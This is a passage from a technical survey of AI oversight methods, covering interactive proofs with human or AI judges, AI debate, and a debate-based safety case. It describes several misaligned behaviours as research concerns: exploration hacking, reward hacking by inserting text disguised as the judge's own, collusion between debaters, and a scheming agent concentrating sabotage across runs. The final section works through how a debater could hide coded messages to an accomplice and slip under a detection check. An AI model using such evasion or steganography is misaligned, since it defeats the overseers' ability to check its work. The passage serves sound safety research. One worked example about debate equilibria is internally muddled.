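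This weaker guarantee is enough for a robust computation. A list is valid if it leads to the claimed output. If the claim is false, the judge's true answers don't lead to that output, and neither does any list that differs from them in at most a fraction ε of its entries. The true list is therefore far from every valid list, and the verifier would very probably reject it.

The verifier doesn't have the true list, though. It has to ask the prover for entries, and the prover may lie. In the known proofs of proximity, the verifier can leave its lookups until the end of the conversation. Chen and colleagues therefore have it request those entries, each consisting of a question and an answer, and check them in two ways:

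- It asks the judge each question and compares the answers.
- It runs an ordinary interactive proof with the prover, to confirm that the computation really asks those questions at those places.

If both checks succeed, the entries very probably match the true list. The second check works without the judge as long as no question depends on an earlier answer.

The number of lookups grows with 1/ε, while the length of the messages grows with εN, where N is the number of answers in the list. For a million answers and ε = 1 percent, these terms are 100 and 10,000, before multiplying by the circuit's depth and some logarithms. The verifier may use a smaller ε than the computation allows. With 0.1 percent, both terms are 1,000, so the messages are shorter but the judge answers more questions.

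### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Suppose a computation first queries the judge about which clauses of a contract are ambiguous, then about whether the definitions resolve those ambiguities. The verifier needs the first-level answers to check that a second-level question is one the computation would produce. An ordinary interactive proof cannot verify those answers, because they come from the judge.

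Chen and colleagues first consider running another proof of proximity, this time on the first-level list. It shows only that *some* list close to the true one leads to those second-level questions. Many lists are close, and they may lead to different questions, because robustness protects only the final output. Spot-checking fails here because the prover can see which second-level entries the verifier has requested before it picks a first-level list to justify them.

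The solution is to have the prover send a *checksum* of each level's list at the start. A small example shows how this works. Five clauses have the true answers 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, where 1 means ambiguous, and the prover may alter at most one of them. The checksum consists of the number of 1s and the sum of their positions:

| List | Number of 1s | Sum of positions |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 (true) | 3 | 8 |
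| 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 13 |

All six checksums are different, so a prover that has sent (4, 10) is committed to altering the second answer and cannot later switch to altering the fifth. A checksum that allows for up to r alterations needs 2r numbers. Lists that are further apart can share a checksum, but two lists within r alterations of the true one cannot, so even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot switch between them.

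In the corrected protocol, each proof of proximity also confirms the checksums. The verifier works backwards from the last level of questions to the first. The first-level questions depend only on the input, so an ordinary interactive proof can confirm them. The prover may still have committed to a slightly false list, but robustness prevents this from changing the output.

### A commitment to every answer

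If computational soundness is enough, a Merkle tree can replace the checksums:

1. The prover sends the root of a Merkle tree over all the questions and answers.
2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that it knows a list with this root, that the computation asks exactly these questions, and that the answers lead to the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and asks the judge those questions.

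The root fixes the whole list before the verifier draws its sample, so the spot-check works even if some questions depend on earlier answers. For ε = 1 percent, the judge answers 200 questions, and a false claim passes the spot-check about 13 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues state a looser error bound of one half, which repetition reduces.

### An oracle that is a polynomial

Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that doesn't need robustness and needs only one oracle query, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial.

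Suppose the oracle squares numbers modulo 101, and the computation queries it at 2 and then 5. The prover finds a polynomial for the queries, G(z) = 3z − 1, with G(1) = 2 and G(2) = 5, and one for the answers, F(z) = 9z² − 6z + 1, with F(1) = 4 and F(2) = 25. Since F(z) = G(z)² for every z, F(z) is the oracle's answer to G(z) even when z is not 1 or 2. The prover commits to both polynomials and proves that these queries and answers lead to the claimed output.

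A lying prover that claims the second answer is 24 must send a different polynomial, such as 9z² − 7z + 2. Suppose the verifier picks the random point z = 10. G(10) is 29, so the oracle answers 29², which is 33 modulo 101. The liar's polynomial gives 24 modulo 101, so the verifier rejects the claim.

This method could verify even the parity of 1,000 answers, because one false answer changes F almost everywhere. But the oracle has to answer a question about 29 that was not part of the computation. Chen and colleagues suggest applying the protocol to databases, since any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial. The verifier would then need a trusted source for the extended values, which generally depend on the whole database. A human judge cannot supply such values.

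The table compares the four protocols. N is the number of oracle answers the computation uses, D the depth of its circuit, L the number of levels of questions, and n the length of the input. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors in the times and query counts, the length of the questions, and the overhead of reducing the error.

| Setting | Soundness | Verifier's time | Oracle queries | Rounds |
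|---|---|---|---|---|
| robust, all questions independent | statistical | εND + 1/ε + n | 1/ε | D |
| robust, L levels of questions | statistical | L(εND + 1/ε + n) | L/ε | LD |
| robust, any questions | computational | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | constant |
| low-degree oracle | computational | n | 1 | log n |

### Rewinding the prover

A developer that runs the prover on its own computers can also fix the list without cryptography. In the protocol of Guan and colleagues, the verifier saves the AI model's state once the model has worked out its answers. The verifier then asks for one entry, restores the saved state, and asks for the next. The model cannot adapt an answer to the verifier's other questions because the saved state contains no record of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use separate copies of a model for the same purpose in cross-examination.

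With this method, the verifier needs about 1/ε oracle queries and gets statistical soundness. After the verifier reads the circuit once in advance, its remaining work depends only on the input, the output and 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with an image classifier as the oracle. The classifier took six pixels of a handwritten digit as input and output whether they suggested a particular digit. The computation took a majority vote over up to 67 million such outputs. The verifier made about 76 queries for an error of one in a trillion, and on the largest task it took 12 percent of the time needed to run the computation directly. The verifier was faster than direct computation only when the computation made more than about seven million queries, and the prover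 took about 60 times as long as direct computation.

So few queries were enough because the votes were lopsided. By the spot-check formula, 76 samples give this error only if a liar must alter roughly 30 percent of the answers. If a liar had to alter only 1 percent, the verifier would need the 2,759 samples in the earlier table. The classifier also always gives the same answer to the same question, unlike many human judges.

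### Signed answers

Goldwasser and Kalai replace the conversation with a short proof that the prover updates after every step, which suits a long exchange with an AI system. For robust computations, the verifier has to keep a secret key that hides which answers it will check, because a prover that knew could tell the truth about those and lie about the rest. Goldwasser and Kalai use a simple majority vote to prove that, with short public parameters and few oracle queries, no deterministic public check can work for all robust computations.

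Anyone can check the proof, however, if the oracle digitally signs each answer together with its question. The prover then cannot alter even one answer without forging a signature, so the method also works for the parity of 1,000 answers. The verifier doesn't have to query the oracle, but the oracle must first answer and sign all 1,000 questions. This is practical for a database that can sign its responses automatically, but it saves no human effort if the oracle is a person and the aim is to have an AI system predict most of their judgements.

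### When human judgement is robust

Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes, so a result that changes with a few human answers means little. This is persuasive when many answers contribute to one judgement. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 90 studies support it, but only 30 do. A liar must alter at least 16 answers to claim a majority, and a verifier who checks 21 randomly chosen studies will catch the lie 99 percent of the time.

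The argument is less persuasive for the legal contract that Chen and colleagues use as an example, because every passage must be correct. If one of 500 clauses lets the other party cancel without notice, the contract is bad. With 20 questions per clause, a liar can hide this flaw by altering one of the 10,000 answers. The verifier would have to check 9,900 answers to have a 99 percent chance of finding the altered one. A client that wanted to know only whether at least 90 percent of the clauses were sound could use a much smaller sample, as long as the true share was not close to 90 percent.

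Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces the effect of random mistakes, but a liar can choose which answers to alter. Suppose 101 lawyers answer each of the 10,000 questions and all agree. To reverse the answer to one question, the liar must alter 51 of the 1,010,000 answers. The share it must alter falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 20,000, and the verifier needs about 91,000 answers to find the flaw. Repetition therefore makes the contract review less robust under their definition. Redundancy helps if it gives the final result several independent sources of support, as with the stable arguments in prover-estimator debate.

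Disagreement between people can also cause the verifier to reject an honest prover. Guan and colleagues define an oracle as a fixed function, and the verifier in these protocols rejects a claim after a single mismatch. If lawyers give the majority answer nine times in ten, an honest prover that reports the majority answer would fail about 46 of 459 checks. The verifier could put each sampled question to 17 lawyers and use their majority answer. The honest prover would then pass all 459 checks more than 99 percent of the time, but the verifier would need 7,803 answers, which would take 260 hours at two minutes each.

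Even if people always agreed, an AI system might predict their answers imperfectly. If one prediction in 1,000 is wrong, an honest prover passes all 459 checks only 63 percent of the time. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) defines a *tolerant* proof of proximity, which must also accept inputs that are close to valid. A spot-check can be tolerant too. Suppose an honest prover gets at most 1 in 1,000 answers wrong and a liar gets at least 1 in 100 wrong. If the verifier checks 1,200 answers and allows up to four mismatches, it has less than a 1 percent chance of rejecting the honest prover and less than a 1 percent chance of accepting the liar.

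### With or without an opponent

The table shows how many answers the verifier needs from a consistent judge to expose a false claim 99 percent of the time. The single-prover figures are for spot-checks, and the debate figures assume an honest opponent that can find the false answer.

| Computation | Debate | Single prover |
|---|---:|---:|
| parity of 1,000 answers | 1 | 990 |
| contract with 10,000 questions and one flaw | 1 | 9,900 |
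| majority of 90 studies, of which 30 support the drug | 1 | 21 |
| any computation with ε = 1 percent and a very long list | 1 | 459 |

Debate always needs fewer answers, but its guarantee fails if both systems prefer the same lie. A spot-check still works in that case if the computation is robust. Developers can test for robustness before they use the system by examining how much each answer influences the result, whereas a system that was honest in training may not be honest later. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

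The single-prover protocols also require the verifier to have a description of the computation, even if it lacks the power to run it. Doubly efficient debate is more flexible because one of the systems can propose the instructions. Chen and colleagues list as an open question how to verify a single prover's work on a task that nobody knows how to describe.

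## Whether AI debaters supply the honest participant

Refereed delegation assumes that one participant is honest, whereas AI debate has to train a debater to be honest. Its designers expect this to work because training rewards winning, and an honest debater should win more often than a liar.

### Honesty as a winning strategy

Brown-Cohen and colleagues model a debate as a *zero-sum game*, in which each debater loses whatever the other gains. Two strategies form an *equilibrium* if neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. They define a debate protocol as successful if, in every equilibrium, the debater that answers the questions gets almost all of them right.

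Suppose a win earns 1 point, a loss costs 1 point, and a truthful debater beats a liar with probability q. The truthful debater's average score is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

Suppose a debater scores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a truthful debater beats an equally skilled liar with probability q. Two equally skilled liars average zero against each other. If q is 0.6, either could average 0.2 by switching to the truth, so a contest between two liars is not an equilibrium. But if q is 0.4, either of two truthful debaters could average 0.2 by starting to lie, so training rewards dishonesty as reliably as it rewards honesty when q is 0.6.

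The case for debate therefore depends on four premises:

- Lies are harder to defend than to refute.
- Training finds the winning strategy.
- The judge's errors do not favour the liar.
- The debaters are of similar strength.

### Whether lies are harder to defend

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the advantage of truth with the example of a large change to a program. One AI system writes the code and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, but the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can check the version in a moment without understanding the rest of the code. Truth has the advantage because a liar's opponent needs to find only one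 such challenge that the liar fails.

Some questions are harder to narrow down this way. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues point out that an experienced researcher may know that a plan will fail without being able to prove it in steps. A dishonest debater can also change a term's definition between subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim won't notice. An obfuscated argument may also contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

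Cross-examination can expose a shifting definition, because a debater has to give consistent answers to separate questions. Prover-estimator debate handles obfuscation but lacks this check. Buhl and colleagues hope that future protocols will combine the two. Knowledge that is hard to express as a step-by-step argument is a less dangerous problem, since it mainly limits which questions a debate can settle.

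### Whether training finds the winning strategy

A system can learn to use a good argument only if it sometimes tries that argument and wins. It could deliberately avoid trying the argument to keep its present behaviour, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. For example, two debaters might never use a strong objection, to hide it from people. Training can also get stuck at a point where no small change improves either debater's score, although a large change would.

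Buhl and colleagues say that developers would need *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that the system isn't passing up large rewards. One possible test is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob against her. If her average reward hardly falls, this is some evidence she was already playing as well as she could. Developers could also compare her performance with the best of many attempts by a model they trust. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to make such guarantees reliable and call this a major gap.

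Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found some encouraging evidence in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In their mathematics experiments, Alice solves a problem and Bob criticises her solution. When the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy eventually peaked at about the usual level. They call this a mild test. A prompt is much easier to override than a goal that a system deliberately protects from training.

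In another, less encouraging experiment, they used the correct answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether Alice's solution was right or wrong. Bob improved only slowly, although a version of him that just had to classify the solutions learned to do so accurately. Even a debater that can tell whether a solution is right may not learn to convince the judge.

### Whether the judge's errors favour the liar

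Random mistakes by the judge slow training but don't change its direction. If each judge is right 58 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 101 judges is right about 95 percent of the time. But if a question misleads most people, adding judges makes a wrong majority verdict more likely.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people judge debates on subjects they don't know. Its five experiments involved 507 people and covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

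The debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Debate therefore helped people correct their beliefs, but the study does not clearly show that truth beats lies more than half the time, because the margin of error is about ten percentage points with an average of about 100 participants per experiment. The debaters also had not been trained to persuade these judges, and q could rise or fall if they were.

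Rhetoric can also sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems debate which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. They rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a human bias, for example by adding jargon, fallacies or extra length. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the change moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side whose arguments were rewritten (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). It did so whether that side was right or wrong.

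An honest debater can use the same tricks, so the result doesn't show that judges favour liars. But a liar that uses them more freely could cancel out a small advantage for the honest side. If the honest side normally won 57.6 percent of debates, a shift of 8.6 points would reduce this to 49 percent. Ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict.

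One remedy is to use several judges. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Buhl and colleagues also suggest letting debaters block questions that people are likely to misjudge. Developers could look for such weaknesses by testing judges on mathematics problems with known answers, but the judges may have different weaknesses on questions without known answers.

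### Whether the debaters are evenly matched

A skilled liar may defeat an honest but weaker opponent. The obvious remedy is to have copies of one model debate each other, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did by training a single model to play both debaters, Alice and Bob.

Even so, the rules can favour one role. In early experiments with no length limit on objections, Bob wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain a subtle error.

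Copies create a different problem. The more alike the debaters are, the more likely they are to make the same mistakes.

### When both debaters believe the same falsehood

Suppose each debater gives a wrong answer to one yes-or-no question in ten. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only one question in 100. Now suppose that 5 percent of questions mislead every debater, and that on the rest they err independently just often enough to keep each debater's error rate at 10 percent. The chance that all of them give the same wrong answer is then much higher:

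| Debaters | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

When debaters share errors, adding more of them cannot reduce the rate at which they are all wrong together below 5 percent. Two identical copies that always gave the same answer would be wrong together on the full 10 percent. No dispute would begin in any of these cases.

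Models from different developers share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random picks. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they had different developers and designs. Better models make fewer mistakes, but other models have more difficulty noticing the ones that remain.

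In an earlier test of 37 models, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that every model got wrong. On some of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer.

Among many different models, at least one could still dispute a wrong answer on most questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model and 84.3 percent for a majority vote. In principle, a protocol that needs only one honest participant could do much better than a vote. But some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7 percent of the time. A model that guessed correctly can start a dispute but may not be able to defend its answer.

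Developers can also force a dispute by assigning opposite sides to two copies of a model, as Carro and colleagues did. If both copies make the same error, however, the one assigned the true answer judges that answer false and may lack the evidence that would show it is true.

An AI judge can have the same blind spot. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked shared mistakes as correct. A panel of judges doesn't necessarily solve this. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes.

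### When debaters agree to deceive

Debaters can share an error without intending to deceive, whereas in *collusion* at least one debater knows the truth and both cooperate to hide it. With only two debaters, collusion leaves no honest participant, so the one-honest guarantee fails.

Zero-sum rewards discourage such a pact because no agreement can raise both debaters' scores. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. If both debaters stay silent about a lie and each wins half the time, each averages zero. If exposing the lie would win nine debates in ten, the debater that exposed it would average 0.8. Debaters that care only about winning therefore have no reason to keep the agreement. Canetti and colleagues make a similar point about strategic provers with opposing goals in refereed learning.

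Two debaters have a reason to collude if they share a goal that outweighs winning, such as leaving a hidden weakness in a program. Copies of one model might share such a goal, and blocking messages between them may not prevent collusion, because each copy can predict what the other will do. Using models from competing developers makes a common goal less likely, but the models can still make the same errors.

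### What happened when weaker models judged

The first experiments gave debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had debaters reveal parts of an image to a limited judge, which then classified images more accurately. Khan and colleagues (2024) hid a text passage from the judge and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about it. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the results further. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that this advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than checking arguments. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate with weaker judges on tasks including mathematics, programming and logic, and found smaller benefits.

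Elasky and colleagues let the judge, a weaker model, see the whole problem and the proposed answer. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote the answer and defended it. In a debate, a critic based on the same model as the proposer also agreed or disagreed with the answer. The judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much debate improved the judge's score compared with hearing only the proposer. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

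| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---:|
| programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did much less checking once the critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

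Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, although in theory many rounds narrow a dispute to one point. The experiment shows the value of a good critic, but it provides little evidence about narrowing because the debates were short and didn't break claims down recursively.

Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they replaced people with weaker AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. None of the voting and discussion methods they tried significantly improved the accuracy of groups of AI judges.

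All these debates used models that had not trained against the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied what happens during training, when a system may learn to fool the judge instead of doing the task (*reward hacking*). Their Alice solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged her answers. Without Bob, she learned to insert text disguised as the judge's own. About 90 percent of her solutions contained such text 30 percent of the way through training. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell.

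With Bob criticising her solutions, accuracy rose to 74.7 percent and stayed there. Training with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Keeping accuracy from falling matters more than the two extra points, because developers would not know when to stop training on questions without known answers.

But only Alice became more truthful. Early in training, Bob often admitted that her solution was correct, but later he rarely did. This happened even when his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, because he earned points only when the judge ruled against her. An honest Bob would have earned less as Alice improved, much as honest validators earn nothing while nobody cheats. With a weaker judge, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting her reply to his criticism partly made up for the judge's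 weakness.

### Overseeing systems far above the judge

In most of these experiments, the judge is only moderately weaker than the debaters. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as this gap grows. They used Elo ratings, which are used in chess to estimate a player's chance of winning from the difference between the two players' ratings. They compared debate with three other games, including one about finding a hidden backdoor in code.

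Elasky and colleagues reported that debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap, but success in every game declined as the overseen system became stronger. They also considered *nested oversight*, in which each system oversees a somewhat stronger one. Smaller gaps make each link more reliable but require a longer chain, which has more places to fail. If each link worked 90 percent of the time and failures were independent, a chain of five would work only 59 percent of the time.

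### A safety case based on debate

A *safety case* is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system will do no serious harm where people use it. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Their main concern is sabotage by the agent, such as a research paper with invented results.

The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. In each run, it spends about 12 hours on a task that would take a person one to two weeks, returns a paper, and loses everything else when the developers reset the data centre. A developer would have to defend four claims:

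1. Training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. That many errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The argument depends on exploration guarantees, a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, reliable human judgement, and a model that imitates that judgement accurately enough to replace people in most training debates. The model might misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent.

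The last claim applies only if no single error can do serious harm. Suppose sabotage requires ten bad actions in one run, the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, and one action in 1,000 is bad. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But a scheming system could concentrate its bad actions in a few runs. At the same error rate, it could take 1,000 bad actions over 1,000 runs, enough to sabotage 100 of them.

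Resetting the data centre makes this kind of coordination harder. A separately trained version of the model also checks each paper in repeated debates, and the developers use only papers that pass every debate. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or its copies might coordinate without communicating because they share the same underlying system.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their safety case is not strong with current techniques. It also doesn't cover settings where a few errors could be disastrous, although they hope to extend some of the methods to those settings. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly. In industries such as nuclear power or aviation, engineers are expected to manage hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have mostly written safety cases to justify deploying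 a finished system. Buhl and colleagues' plan to keep training during use answers part of this objection.

### Honest debaters with hidden aims

In September 2026, Holland and colleagues argued that a debater can tell the truth, win the debate and still pursue an aim the judge doesn't know about. Different true arguments can lead to the same verdict, and the debater chooses among them. In their example, a debater could prove that a bridge is unsafe by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The judge would reach the right verdict but might also form an untested opinion about the maintenance.

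The debater could also use its choice of examples as a code. Suppose each of many questions asks for one faulty weld, and the bridge has as many faulty welds on its left side as on its right. To send "yes", the debater names a weld on the left 55 percent of the time, and to send "no", 45 percent of the time. Every answer is correct, but an accomplice who knows the code could read the message correctly about 84 percent of the time from 100 answers, and more than 99.9 percent of the time from 1,000.

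In doubly efficient debate, Alice can hide such a message in the probabilities she states. Holland and colleagues show that the information she conveys in each round grows with the square of how far she shifts those probabilities, so if she halves the shift, she needs about four times as many rounds to send the same message.

The proposed check for persistent discrepancies can detect a constant shift one tenth as large if it covers 100 rounds instead of one. In the model, Alice wins at least three in five debates about true claims if she reports honestly, but at most one in 150 if she uses a shift large enough for the check to detect. Shifts that alternate between too high and too low would cancel out and escape detection. The check also needs a correct probability to compare with each statement, but there is no such standard for how often an honest debater should mention the bridge's maintenance.
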